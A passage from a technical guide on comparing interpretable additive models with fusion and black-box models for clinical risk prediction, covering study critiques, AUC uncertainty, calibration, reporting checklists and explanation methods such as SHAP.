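Each expert g_ik takes only variable i as input. For each variable, the weights r_ik sum to 1 and depend on all the variables. For the scan finding above, one expert could give 0.9 and another 0.3. The model would use the first at age 50, the second at 85, and an equal mixture of the two, 0.6, halfway between those ages. The prediction is still a sum with one number per variable, and the plot for each variable shows a band between the lowest and highest expert outputs.

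A penalty λ on the differences between experts controls the width of the band. With a very large λ the experts agree and the model becomes purely additive. The researchers compared AUCs on two intensive-care datasets:

| Model | MIMIC-II | MIMIC-III |
|---|---|---|
| Neural additive model | 0.834 | 0.813 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 0.835 | 0.809 |
| Neural additive experts | 0.847 | 0.825 |
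| Explainable boosting machine with pairs | 0.848 | 0.821 |
| XGBoost | 0.844 | 0.819 |
| Unrestricted network | 0.835 | 0.815 |

The experts improved on the neural additive model by 0.012 to 0.013, about as much as adding pairwise terms did. The standard deviations were 0.014 and 0.006, so the gain on MIMIC-II could be chance. The unrestricted network can represent any interaction but did no better than the additive models on MIMIC-II, another sign that a model that can use interactions does not necessarily benefit from them.

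The trade-off is clearer in data on California house prices. For each variable, Xiong and colleagues calculate the share of the variation in its contribution that its own value explains. They measure additivity as the average of these shares.

| Penalty λ | Additivity | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.52 | 0.451 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.458 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.515 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.582 |

Reducing additivity from that of a purely additive model to 0.90 gives roughly half of the total gain in accuracy, and reducing it to 0.64 gives nearly all of it. But at λ = 1, a house's longitude is often not enough to determine what longitude contributed to its price. The model can also assign an interaction between age and kidney function to either variable, so the division of credit is again arbitrary.

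These datasets are all tables without images. The same idea could be applied to an image term by computing several scores from the scan and letting the clinical variables determine which score is used. A doctor could then see, for example, that the same scan would contribute between +0.3 and +0.9 depending on the patient's clinical variables, and that it contributes +0.6 for this patient.

### Attributing the gap

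Separating the effects of interactions from those of training requires predictions from the additive model, the fusion model, and the fusion model after projection. Hessel and Lee also recommend reporting a constant prediction and the best model for each single source.

1. Fit the additive and fusion models with the same image network, starting weights, patients and tuning effort.
2. Check that the fusion model can learn an interaction at all. Keep the real scans and clinical variables, but simulate outcomes that depend on the product of an image measurement and a clinical variable. If the trained model doesn't lose accuracy after projection here, a similar result on the real outcomes means little.
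3. Project the fusion model trained on the real outcomes, using the test patients' log-odds.
4. Compare the three log-losses on those same patients, with confidence intervals for the differences.

Suppose the additive model has a log-loss of 0.400, the projection 0.372 and the fusion model 0.368. The fusion model's log-loss is 0.032 lower than the additive model's, but removing its cross-modal interactions raises its log-loss by only 0.004. The other 0.028 comes from something else, such as better training or interactions among the clinical variables.

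| Result | Likely explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The projection matches the fusion model, and both beat the additive model | Better training, or interactions among clinical variables | Improve the additive model's terms and training |
| The projection is clearly worse than the fusion model, and so is the additive model | Useful cross-modal interactions | Look for one or two that a named term can express |
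| The projection is clearly worse than the fusion model, but the additive model matches it | The scan and clinical variables share information, so the projection exaggerates the loss | Keep the additive model |
| The fusion model is worse than the additive model | Overfitting | Keep the additive model |

Training can explain the first result. *SYNPRED* (2026) trained a model on several medical sources together and found that it predicted better from a single source, especially from images that were weak predictors on their own. An additive model can benefit from this joint training if it starts with the fusion model's image network. It can also learn to reproduce the projection's log-odds, which are already the sum of an image part and a clinical part.

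For the second result, the difference between each patient's original and projected log-odds shows where the interactions are. The builder could plot this difference against the image score separately for younger and older patients to see whether age changes the effect of the scan. The builder should make such plots on training or validation patients, add the suspected term to the additive model, and then test the expanded model on new patients. If adding the product of age and the image score recovers most of the loss, the model needs one more coefficient instead of a fusion network.

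## Comparing the model with logistic regression, random forests and boosted trees

Most clinical papers fit the additive model, logistic regression, a random forest and boosted trees to the same patients and report the AUCs side by side. Few project a fusion model onto its closest additive version. The mortality model paper by Ulloa Cerna and colleagues has an early side-by-side comparison that included video, and it gives enough detail to show how a table of AUCs can mislead.

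### The echocardiography mortality model

The model predicts whether a patient will die within a year of an echocardiogram (a heart ultrasound). The researchers had 31,278 videos from 26,793 patients at Geisinger, a health system in Pennsylvania. For 4,977 of the videos (16%), the patient died within the year.

The inputs fell into three groups. The clinical data were 100 variables, 90 of them diagnosis codes and the rest basic facts such as age, weight, heart rate and cholesterol. The echo measurements were 49 numbers that clinicians or technicians took from the ultrasound, such as the ejection fraction, the percentage of blood that leaves the heart with each beat. The video was two seconds of a single standard view, which a small network with 4,237 parameters reduced to one score. The table gives the AUCs.

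| Inputs | Additive network | Logistic regression | Random forest | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical data | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Echo measurements | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Video | 0.73 | – | – | – |
| Clinical data and measurements | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| All three | 0.82 | – | – | – |

Each AUC is an average over five random splits, with a standard deviation of 0.02 or less.

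With clinical data and measurements together, the four models scored almost the same, which supports the paper's conclusion that the additive network matched the black boxes. On clinical data alone, the network scored 0.03 below both tree models and 0.01 below logistic regression. Logistic regression is a special case of the network, because a polynomial can be a straight line, so the network's lower score is due to poor training, overfitting or chance. The 0.03 gap therefore probably overstates how much performance is lost here by requiring the model to be additive. Logistic regression is also additive, and it scored only 0.02 below the tree models.

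These figures come from the 2019 version of the preprint. The preprint now has the same title as a 2025 journal paper, *A Large-scale Multimodal Study for Predicting Mortality Risk*, by Ulloa Cerna, vanMaanen and colleagues, so it helps to name the version when quoting an AUC.

### What the table leaves out

The comparison models did not receive the video. If the full additive model had reached 0.85, it would have been unclear whether its design or the extra input was responsible. Giving the trees the video would have been easy, because the last hidden layer of the video network has only four units, whose outputs could be added as four columns. Yang and colleagues (2026) similarly gave an XGBoost classifier both patient records and images from four echocardiogram views. In their study of 26,936 patients, it screened for heart disease better than models using either source alone.

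The video had the largest weight in the full model, 3.86 compared with 1.72 for heart rate and 1.36 for age, yet the AUC stayed at 0.82. One reason is that each weight multiplies a transformed input, so an input's contribution also depends on how much its transformed value varies between patients.

The bigger reason is probably that the video shares information with the other inputs. Adding the video to the model lowered the weight for age from 2.84 to 1.36. The researchers report that, with the first weight, going from age 18 to 110 multiplies the odds of death by 17. With the second weight, the odds would be multiplied by about 4 if the age curve kept its shape. The video score may therefore capture part of the effect of age, along with some of the information in the 49 measurements from the same examination.

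Ulloa Cerna and colleagues suggest that one view was too little, since an examination usually produces 20 to 40 videos. Their group's *A deep neural network to enhance prediction of 1-year mortality* (2018) used 723,754 videos from 27,028 patients, about 27 each, and reached an AUC of 0.839. Health Imaging's *Geisinger doctors see 13% boost in all-cause mortality predictions* describes a later video network, trained on more than 34,000 patients, that beat a model built from hand-picked variables. More video may well help, but it matters more whether adding video to a full set of records and measurements improves predictions. Extra sources often don't. *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements* found that neither source measurably improved predictions of 30-day mortality in intensive care when added to structured records.

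#### Weak tests and rounded numbers

The significance tests compared sets of inputs, not types of model. They were also very weak. With five runs and a significance level of 0.002, a paired t-test finds a significant difference only if the average difference is more than three times the standard deviation of the differences. The researchers therefore found no significant difference between clinical data (0.78) and video alone (0.73). Because the tests can miss a gap of 0.05, a non-significant result is not evidence that the video added nothing.

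Rounding AUCs to two decimals can hide differences large enough to matter. Models with reported AUCs of 0.82 and 0.81 could differ by 0.019 (0.824 and 0.805) or by only 0.001 (0.815 and 0.814). A comparison of models needs AUCs to three decimals and a confidence interval for their difference.

#### The same patient on both sides of a split

The paper describes an 80/20 split of "the dataset" and doesn't mention keeping each patient's videos together. There are 4,485 more videos than patients. If the researchers split by video, up to about 23% of the test videos came from patients who also had videos in the data used to build the model.

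Such leakage would probably favour the tree models. A random forest can identify a returning patient from an exact combination of height, weight and diagnoses, and two examinations of one person often have the same outcome. A sum of smooth polynomials can hardly identify patients in this way. The leakage would therefore make the performance lost through additivity look larger than it is.

A second leak affects every model in the table. For blood pressure, heart rate, weight and cholesterol, the researchers used the measurement closest to the echocardiogram, up to six months before or after it. A value taken three months afterwards exists only if the patient was still alive then. They also interpolated some missing values from a patient's earlier and later examinations, which is possible only for people who came back. All these AUCs are therefore probably higher than a hospital would get when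 predicting on the day of the scan.

#### Probabilities that are too high

Ulloa Cerna and colleagues weighted the loss so that deaths and survivals counted equally, although survivals were 5.3 times as common. This adds about log 5.3 = 1.67 to the model's constant. A patient with a true risk of 10% would get a prediction of about 37%, and a rule to act when the predicted risk exceeds 20% would include everyone with a true risk above about 4.5%.

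The AUC doesn't detect the problem, and the paper reports no calibration. Subtracting 1.66 from the constant would correct it, though the result should be checked on held-out patients. It would be simpler to train the model without class weights.

### How precise an AUC difference is

Hanley and McNeil published a formula in 1982 for the standard error of an AUC, A, with n₁ patients who had the outcome and n₀ who did not:

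$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{A(1-A) + (n_1-1)(Q_1-A^2) + (n_0-1)(Q_2-A^2)}{n_1 n_0}$$

where Q₁ = A/(2−A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1+A). The Zurich stroke cohort had 75 unfavourable outcomes among 407 patients. An AUC of 0.81 then has a standard error of 0.032, and a 95% interval from about 0.75 to 0.87.

The rarer outcome, here the bad one, limits the precision. Doubling the number of patients with a good outcome would reduce the standard error only from 0.032 to 0.031, while doubling the number with a bad outcome would reduce it to 0.023.

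For a paired difference between two models, the standard error also depends on the correlation r between their AUC estimates:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{diff}} = \text{SE}\,\sqrt{2(1-r)}$$

The correlation is high when the models rank patients in nearly the same order. The table uses the stroke cohort's numbers, and its last column assumes the same proportion of bad outcomes.

| Correlation r | 95% margin with 75 events | Events needed for a margin of ±0.01 |
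|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | ±0.062 | about 2,870 |
| 0.9 | ±0.028 | about 570 |
| 0.97 | ±0.015 | about 170 |

A study with 75 events therefore can't distinguish a loss of 0.01 from no loss, whichever row applies. If the models are equally good and r is 0.9, a study needs about 290 events to have an 80% chance of showing that the loss is smaller than 0.02.

*Predictors of Six-Month Functional Outcome After Chronic Subdural Hematoma Surgery* compares models using data from 78 patients who had surgery for bleeding around the brain. Logistic regression had an AUC of 0.881, XGBoost 0.885 and a random forest 0.870. The researchers estimated that they had an 80% chance of detecting a difference in AUC only if it was at least 0.031, about twice the gap between the highest and lowest of these values. They warn that the lack of a significant difference is not evidence that the models are equivalent, which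 many similar papers don't mention.

#### Lucky splits and repeated tests

A single small test set can also produce large differences between models that wouldn't appear in another sample. In *Predicting 6-month decisional regret among family surrogate decision-makers of ICU patients*, XGBoost's AUC fell from 0.999 in training to 0.722 in the test set, while logistic regression's rose from 0.780 to 0.875. Models usually do slightly worse on new people, so a rise of 0.095 suggests that the split happened to suit logistic regression. Its test-set lead of 0.153 over XGBoost is therefore probably too large. XGBoost's near-perfect training score also suggests that a more strongly regularized version might have done better.

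*An interpretable multimodal machine learning model integrating transvaginal ultrasound and clinical features* has a better design, since all ten algorithms received the same image and clinical features. Logistic regression had the highest test AUC, at 0.906, compared with 0.871 for XGBoost (p = 0.044). But this was one of nine comparisons with logistic regression, and none had a p-value below 0.006, the threshold after a simple correction for nine tests.

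The tree ensembles' training AUCs of 0.97 to 0.99 are weaker evidence of overfitting than the same paper suggests. A random forest's trees fit its training patients closely, so its AUC on them is normally close to 1, even when it predicts well for new patients.

#### The falls study

Paired comparisons can detect very small differences between models when there are enough patients. Yan and Tsaftaris (2026), in *Explainable AI to Guide the Design of Interpretable Prediction Models*, predicted falls and related injuries within a year among 220,341 Scottish patients aged 50 or older, 8,489 of whom had such an event. They trained a random survival forest and used SHAP to find which variables it ignored, which needed nonlinear terms and which interacted. They then used these findings to revise a Cox regression.

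The revised regression had a C-index of 0.719 (95% interval 0.708 to 0.731), compared with 0.715 (0.702 to 0.727) for the original. The two intervals largely overlap, but the interval for the difference, 0.001 to 0.007, excludes zero. The improvement is small, with the revised regression correctly ordering about four more pairs of patients in every 1,000.

Both models are Cox regressions, so the 0.004 difference doesn't measure how much performance a transparent model loses compared with a black box. The study is more useful as an example of how to use a black-box model to improve a transparent one. When Yan and Tsaftaris started from all 409 available variables, revising the regression using the forest cut it from 423 parameters to 129, raised the C-index from 0.713 to 0.722 and improved the calibration slope from 0.846 to 0.952. The revised models include a few interactions, such as age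 with frailty in the smaller one, but each is a named term that a doctor can inspect.

### Running a fair comparison

Before seeing any results, the builder should first decide how much loss of performance to tolerate and write down that margin. Ebrahim (2026), in *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction*, registered such margins in advance. If the whole 95% interval for a difference lay within the margin, the models counted as equivalent. If the interval lay wholly outside it, one model counted as better. Any other result was inconclusive, and small studies should report inconclusive results far more often.

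An equivalence margin can also be too wide. In 12 of Ebrahim's 48 main scenarios, even an oracle using every patient's true risk was classed as equivalent to a regression. For an additive model, a loss of 0.02 in AUC might be acceptable for sorting a waiting list but too large for deciding on surgery.

#### Patients and timing

All of a patient's scans and records belong on the same side of every split. *Evidence-Guided Multimodal Risk Prediction Framework for Severe COVID-19 Outcomes* (Khan, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) did this for 784 patients with CT scans and emergency records. Testing on data from a later period than the training data is better still, because it resembles how a hospital would use the model.

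The builder should also set the time at which the model makes its prediction and remove all data recorded after it. Imputation, scaling and variable selection must use only the training patients' data. The image network must also be trained only on these patients, although it can be pre-trained on data from people outside the dataset.

#### Equal inputs

Every model should receive the same information, in four stages:

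| Inputs for every model | What the stage tests |
|---|---|
| Clinical variables | Whether curves and interactions among them help |
| The same, plus measurements from the image | Whether a human reading of the image helps |
| The same, plus one image score | Whether the network sees anything more, and whether trees gain by combining its score with other variables |
| The same, plus the image network's last-layer features | Whether a single score discards useful information |

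As with any two-stage model, the image scores must come from networks that never saw the patient.

The last stage can put a random forest at a disadvantage. If there are 128 image features and ten clinical variables, and the forest draws 12 columns at random for each split, fewer than one of those 12 will be a clinical variable on average. Reducing the image features to a handful, or tuning the number of columns drawn per split, avoids this.

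Khan and colleagues changed the inputs and the algorithm at the same time. Gradient boosting on records had an AUC of 0.715, logistic regression on CT features had an AUC of 0.772, and a weighted combination of the two predictions had an AUC of 0.782. Part of the gap between records and CT could come from the choice of algorithm. A table of results for every algorithm on each set of inputs would have shown whether it did.

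#### Equal effort

Researchers usually put more effort into a new model than into the models they compare it with. For each fit of the bivariate additive model, Koike tried ten random starts and kept the one with the lowest training loss. This selection did not use test data, but Koike ran the linear models, single trees and XGBoost only once, with default settings.

A fair comparison might try 50 random configurations of each model and score them all by log-loss on the same held-out patients. For logistic regression, the configurations should vary the penalty and include splines. Without splines, beating logistic regression shows only that straight lines were a poor choice. The most important settings are the minimum leaf size and the number of variables tried at each split for a random forest, and the depth, learning rate and number of trees for boosted trees.

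Trying many configurations creates its own bias. Suppose 50 configurations are equally good and their measured AUCs vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.01. If those errors are independent, the best of them will look about 0.02 better than it is. Nested validation removes this advantage:

1. Divide the patients into five groups and set one aside.
2. Within the other four, use cross-validation to choose the best configuration of each model.
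3. Refit the chosen configurations on all four groups and predict the outcomes of the fifth.
4. Repeat until every patient has one prediction from each type of model, made without using that patient's data.

With five inner folds, this takes 1,255 fits per model, which is easy for a regression but impractical for an image network. A compromise is to fix the image network's settings in advance and tune only the parts of the model that come after it. Producing out-of-sample scores within each outer round still requires training 25 image networks in total.

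Neural networks and forests also need to be trained with several random seeds, but more seeds don't make up for too few patients, because even a hundred runs on data with 75 events use the same 75 people who had the event.

#### Paired differences and probabilities

The interval for the difference between two models comes from resampling patients, as in the test of whether a scan adds anything. Each resample should keep all of a patient's scans together. The interval accounts for variation in the test patients but not in the training patients, so it is useful to also repeat the whole procedure with new splits.

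Boosted trees often give probabilities that are too extreme, and simple recalibration can correct much of this. If one model is recalibrated, all of them should be, and the paper should report log-loss and calibration before and after.

Net benefit measures whether the differences affect decisions. For a policy of treating everyone above a risk threshold t, it is

$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{\text{true positives}}{N} - \frac{\text{false positives}}{N}\cdot\frac{t}{1-t}$$

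At a threshold of 20%, finding one patient who will have the outcome is worth treating four who won't. Suppose that, among 1,000 patients, XGBoost flags 100 who will have the outcome and 150 who won't, while the additive model flags 98 and 142. The additive model misses two more patients but leads to eight fewer unnecessary treatments, so both models have a net benefit of 0.0625. XGBoost could have the higher AUC and be no more useful at this threshold. If 160 of the 1,000 will have the outcome, treating everyone has a net benefit of −0.05 and treating nobody has zero, so using either model is better than doing either of those.

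#### Another hospital

External testing should start with the models exactly as they were developed. A second test can then apply the same recalibration to each model, using local patients. On Ebrahim's real clinical datasets, every model lost calibration when the event rate changed between populations, but recalibrating on 500 local patients largely restored it.

Recalibrating on a smaller local sample can make calibration worse. In one simulated scenario with a 10% event rate and 500 training patients, refitting the intercept and slope on 100 local patients more than doubled a model's average calibration error, from 0.015 to 0.035. Recalibrating with flexible curves did even worse.

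### What larger comparisons found

As Ebrahim recounts, the usual historical reference, a 2019 systematic review by Christodoulou and colleagues, found that earlier machine-learning methods performed no better than logistic regression in clinical prediction. Machine learning did look better in the comparisons that the reviewers judged to be at high risk of bias, which is a good reason to check how a comparison was made before trusting its results.

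Reviews that average the AUCs of separate studies are less informative, because each model was tested on different patients. *Systematic evaluation of predictive models for futile recanalization before thrombectomy* covers stroke patients who don't recover well after doctors reopen the blocked artery. Regression models averaged 0.83 and machine-learning models 0.81, with machine-learning AUCs ranging from 0.65 to 0.98. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of risk prediction models for anastomotic leak* found the opposite, with 0.846 for machine learning and 0.775 for regression, but from only two and four studies, respectively.

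Differences of this size can occur even when the method is the same. Ulloa Cerna and colleagues got 0.81 from a random forest in their video study, whereas their group had earlier reported 0.84 for a random forest at the same health system. They attribute the difference to the patients, since those with raw videos were sicker.

Comparisons of many algorithms on the same datasets avoid this problem. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets, 79 of which had a yes/no outcome. For numerical outcomes, explainable boosting machines and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, were usually the most accurate. For yes/no outcomes, no method was consistently best, and dataset characteristics such as the number of samples or the balance of the classes didn't reliably predict which would be.

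For a clinician predicting a yes/no outcome, a benchmark therefore can't replace a comparison on local data. Billa and colleagues also removed incomplete rows and columns, so their tables are tidier than most hospital records. They tested no random forests, boosted trees or other black boxes, so their study can't measure how much accuracy is lost by choosing a transparent model. They cite an earlier comparison of additive models, by Kruschel and colleagues, as strong evidence against a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

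#### Tabular foundation models

Tabular foundation models have become serious comparators because they need no tuning and do well on small samples. Ebrahim tested whether their predicted probabilities are accurate, using simulated patients with known risks because a real patient's true risk is unknown. The 48 main scenarios varied the number of training patients (200 to 3,000), the event rate (3%, 10% or 30%) and the relationship between predictors and outcome (four shapes, including one with interactions).

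The reference was a logistic regression with a penalty that keeps it stable when events are few, and a correction that makes the average prediction match the observed event rate. TabPFN-3.5's calibration error was equivalent to the regression's in 44 scenarios and smaller in 4. Those four scenarios all had 200 patients and an event rate of 3%, or about six events. In a further 1,000 randomly drawn designs, the foundation models were better than the regression by more than the margin in 25% to 38%, and never worse by more than that. They are therefore strong models to compare against on small datasets, though they are far from reliable there.

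An additive model with smooth curves had the worst calibration of all the methods at 200 patients. Its average error was 0.043 to 0.053, compared with 0.018 to 0.040 for the penalised regression. This supports starting with straight lines when events are scarce. Larger samples helped, but even with 3,000 patients and an event rate of 10%, the regression, TabPFN-3.5 and Mitra-v2 (another foundation model) each had an accurate average risk, intercept and slope in only 63% to 78% of samples.

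A third foundation model, TabICLv2, shows why ranking models by AUC isn't enough. Its developers set it to divide every log-odds value by 0.9, which makes the predictions more extreme but doesn't change the AUC. With 3,000 patients and a true event rate of 3%, its average prediction was about 2.4%. In scenarios with a 10% event rate, removing the division reduced the calibration error, by about half in the largest samples.

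### What TRIPOD+AI and PROBAST+AI require

TRIPOD+AI, published in 2024, is a 27-item checklist for reporting studies of clinical prediction models, whether the model is a regression or a neural network. Researchers should report where the patients came from, how they defined and measured the predictors and the outcome, how they chose the sample size, and how they handled missing values. They should also describe how they divided the data, built and tuned the model, and measured its performance, including calibration. If they adjusted for a rare outcome, as the echocardiography researchers did with class weights, they should explain why and say whether they recalibrated the predictions. Other items cover fairness between groups of patients and access to the protocol, data and code.

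PROBAST+AI, published in 2025, is a tool for judging studies of prediction models. It has separate questions for developing a model and for evaluating it, grouped under participants and data sources, predictors, outcome, and analysis. A fully reported study can still be biased, so readers need both a reporting guideline and PROBAST+AI. Neither sets a minimum AUC or a limit on how much accuracy can be given up for transparency.

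The echocardiography model's most serious problem under PROBAST+AI is probably in its predictors, because some values date from after the moment of prediction. The analysis would also raise concerns about the missing calibration and the unexplained handling of patients with several videos. The researchers could address all three problems without changing the architecture, by dropping the later measurements, splitting the data by patient and correcting the constant.

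## Checking the explanations and what clinicians do with them

A model that does well in a fair comparison can still be dangerous to use. The comparison measures how well it predicts outcomes for patients who received the usual care, but a hospital may want to use the predictions to change that care.

### The pneumonia model that made asthma look protective

In the mid-1990s, a project at several institutions used machine learning to predict which pneumonia patients would die, with the aim of admitting high-risk patients to hospital and treating the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. But a less accurate system, which learned readable rules, found that patients with asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia than other patients.

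Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that patients with a history of asthma really did die less often, because they usually went straight to intensive care and the treatment there worked so well. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit could have sent asthmatics home without the treatment that was keeping them alive.

The researchers knew several ways to repair the asthma problem in a neural network, but they rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what else the networks had learned. They chose logistic regression, where they could change the asthma coefficient directly. They assumed that the networks had learned the asthma pattern too. Nobody demonstrated this, though it is likely for flexible models trained on the same data.

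Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted boosted curves and ten pairwise terms to data from 14,199 of the project's patients, 1,542 of whom had died. Their model's AUC was 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, probably for similar reasons. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the old rule-based system had learned no rules about chest pain or heart disease, so nobody in the 1990s knew about those patterns.

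### Why a contribution is not the effect of changing an input

As an invented example of what the asthma term measures, suppose 11% of pneumonia patients without asthma die, wherever doctors treat them. Among patients with asthma, 8% die with intensive care, which nearly all of them receive, but 20% would die without it. If the groups are otherwise alike, the model learns an asthma contribution of about −0.35. The right value for deciding whom to send home would be about +0.70.

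Each number is correct for a different purpose. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, calls the unedited pneumonia model good for health insurers, who want to know what will happen under usual care. It needs repair before anyone uses it to choose treatment.

Caruana and colleagues' second model, which predicts readmission to hospital within 30 days, can also mislead clinicians who read its associations as causes. Patients with 100 to 200 outpatient visits in the past year have a lower predicted risk. Many of them are dialysis patients who already see a doctor once or twice a week, so booking extra appointments for other patients wouldn't necessarily lower their risk. For one patient, six drugs, several of them for cancer, together add more than 1.5 to the log-odds of readmission. The drugs are a sign of serious illness, and stopping them could make the patient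 worse.

The same applies to an ordinary curve. If the blood pressure term is 0.4 lower at 140 than at 180, that is a difference between patients with different pressures, and it doesn't predict what a drug would do for one patient. Estimating the drug's effect requires a randomised trial, or explicit assumptions about everything that affects both blood pressure and the outcome.

### Reviewing a fitted model

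A review can follow this order:

1. Ask a doctor to write down the expected direction of each clinical variable before seeing its curve.
2. Plot each curve above a histogram of the patients' values, with a band showing how much it varies between resamples.
3. Flag wrong directions, sudden jumps and reversals.
4. Look for the cause of each one: too few patients, coding errors, treatment, or overlap with another variable.
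5. Keep, constrain, edit or remove the term, and record the reason.

The histogram often shows whether there are enough patients to support a change in the curve. In the pneumonia model, risk appears to fall after age 100, but very few patients were over 95, and the uncertainty band there is wide enough to include a flat line. Caruana attributes nearly all jumps at round numbers to human behaviour or policy. A small rise at 67, for example, might reflect retirement and changes in health insurance.

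In *Interpretability, Then What?*, Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022) built a tool for editing curves on screen and used it with doctors on two models. One was the pneumonia model, and the other used records of 26,564 children to predict treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The table shows some of the doctors' decisions.

| Model | What the curve showed | Suspected cause | Decision |
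|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | Asthma lowers risk | Earlier and more intensive care | Set the term to zero |
| Pneumonia | Risk falls after age 100 | Few patients, or unusually healthy ones | Hold it level with slightly younger patients |
| Sepsis | Risk dips at 103–104°F | Doctors waiting to see if fever drugs work | Flatten the dip |
| Sepsis | Risk wobbles at high breathing rates | No medical explanation | Force the curve to rise |
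| Sepsis | Risk jumps at very high blood pressure | Measurement errors | Keep it, since a false alarm is safer than a missed case |

They considered a straight line for the breathing rate but decided against it because the original curve had a plateau at moderately raised rates, which are common in children with asthma or bronchiolitis who don't have sepsis. Constraining the curve never to fall removed the wobbles and kept the plateau.

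Finding the cause is the weakest step, because a doctor can think of a plausible explanation for almost any bump in a curve. The pneumonia curve also jumps at about 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that doctors may treat patients over 85 differently, or that the jump is an artefact, and propose refitting on another sample to see whether it persists. Wang and colleagues smoothed out the jump without reporting such a test. A more basic problem with their sepsis model is that it predicts whether a child received treatment, so its curves partly describe doctors' past decisions.

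Large models are much harder to review. The readmission model has 4,456 terms, and nobody will study that many plots. Caruana and colleagues suggest sorting the terms by importance and list several ways to measure it. For safety, the most useful measure is the largest contribution a term can make to any patient's prediction, because a term that endangers a small group may hardly affect the AUC.

An image term has no curve to inspect. The reviewer can instead plot its score against each clinical variable and look at the scans with the highest and lowest scores, but this is a much weaker check.

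### What an edit does to calibration

Centring every term in an additive model fixes the average log-odds but not the average probability, so removing terms can change the average predicted risk. Caruana and colleagues centre their terms and state that removing one therefore introduces no bias, which would mean that a model with no terms predicts the observed event rate for everyone. This is only approximately true. For example, if the constant is −2.5 and the sum of the terms varies normally with a standard deviation of 1, the average predicted risk is 10.5%, but without the terms everyone's predicted risk is 7.6%. Removing one small term causes a much smaller shift, which the builder can measure and correct.

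Calibration within the edited group is harder to judge. In the invented example, setting the asthma term to zero raises the predicted risk for asthmatics from 8% to about 11%. Because 8% of asthmatics in the hospital's records died, calibration and log-loss look worse after the edit. Changing the term to +0.70 raises the prediction to 20%, which makes them look worse still, even though 20% is the right figure for deciding whom to send home. Testing on held-out patients can't show whether the edit is right, because those patients received the same treatment as the training patients. A paper should report calibration before and after the edit, both overall and in the affected group, and state which decision the model is meant to support.

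Two shortcuts in correcting the asthma term can leave part of the error in place or create a new one. If the builder deletes asthma and refits the model, the terms for chronic lung disease and wheezing can absorb part of the protective pattern. Changing the fitted asthma term and leaving the others alone avoids this. If the builder raises the asthma term and then adjusts the constant to match the observed death rate, the predictions for everyone without asthma become too low.

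Most edits barely change overall accuracy. When Wang and colleagues kept the age curve flat after age 100, accuracy on their sample of 5,000 fell by only 0.0004, but that drop represented two new errors among the 28 patients affected, who were disproportionately women. One of seven data scientists who tried the editing tool worried that anyone could add "whatever relationship they want". The tool logs every edit and lets users reverse it, but the log can't show whether an edit was medically right.

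### Post-hoc explanations of fusion models

A fusion model has no curves to review, so its builders usually estimate each input's contribution after training. *Explainable Multimodal Deep Learning Integrating Imaging and Clinical Data* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this with SHAP for a network that detects potentially malignant mouth lesions. The network combines white-light photographs, fluorescence photographs and 23 yes/no questions, and had an AUC of 0.952 in data from 667 people. For one patient, the white-light image counted against a lesion, the fluorescence image counted in favour, and the questionnaire decided the result. A doctor who saw this explanation could reasonably take more photographs.

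That is useful, but all three patients shown were correctly identified cases, so they don't show whether the explanations would reveal an error. The specialist who decided the true label also considered risk factors and history, which may inflate the questionnaire's importance. You et al. warn that SHAP values are not causal and depend on the chosen comparison patients and the model's stability.

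The September 2026 Alzheimer's study by Brima and colleagues shows that explanations can depend on the model. The researchers gave the same clinical values to two fusion networks, one that joined the image and clinical features and one that used cross-attention. For three example patients, the networks predicted the same diagnoses, two of them correct, but the SHAP values for the clinical variables differed. The researchers didn't measure how large or common such differences were across all patients.

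Two networks can reach the same diagnosis in different ways, just as two additive models can divide a prediction differently among their inputs, so a difference in SHAP values doesn't necessarily mean that SHAP is wrong. But a reader also has to trust that SHAP's approximation is accurate. Presenting either network's values as the reasons for a patient's diagnosis is therefore misleading.

#### Measuring contributions by covering the inputs

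Gapp, Tappeiner and colleagues (2025), in *What are you looking at?*, measure how much a model relies on each source by occlusion, applied to single clinical variables as well as image patches. They add up the absolute changes in the output for each source. With d_i as the average total for source i, its share is

$$m_i = \frac{d_i}{\sum_j d_j}$$

They compared convolutional networks with vision transformers, a newer type of image network, on three tasks. They measured performance by AUC for the first two tasks and by C-index for the third.

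| Task | Image network | Share from the image | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray with written report | Convolutional | 59% | 0.892 |
| | Transformer | 2% | 0.904 |
| Retinal photograph with patient data | Convolutional | 92% | 0.907 |
| | Transformer | 67% | 0.798 |
| Head and neck CT with patient data | Convolutional | 65% | 0.705 |
| | Transformer | 0% | 0.605 |

On chest X-rays, two models with similar AUCs relied on the image to very different degrees, so the image's share is a poor measure of how informative an X-ray is. It is still useful for finding faults in training. For example, the last model ignored the CT scan and had a C-index of 0.605, while the same kind of image network trained on the scan alone reached 0.678.

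The shares have limits. The method adds up absolute changes, so two clinical variables that contribute +1 and −1 count as 2, even though they cancel out. Very small patches make the image look unimportant, because hiding a few pixels barely changes the prediction. Masked images can also look unlike anything in the training data, and the method doesn't model interactions between sources.

#### What these methods offer

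Post-hoc methods can explain models that additive designs can't replace. If a fusion model predicts better because of interactions, SHAP can partly explain its predictions without reducing its accuracy. Occlusion only requires running the model, so a hospital can apply it to software it has bought. Heat maps suggest where to look in a scan, which is also useful for an additive model's image term.

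SHAP gives no new information about the clinical terms of a purely additive model. When computed on the log-odds with the training patients as the comparison group, the SHAP values equal the terms' centred contributions.

### Can doctors read the curves?

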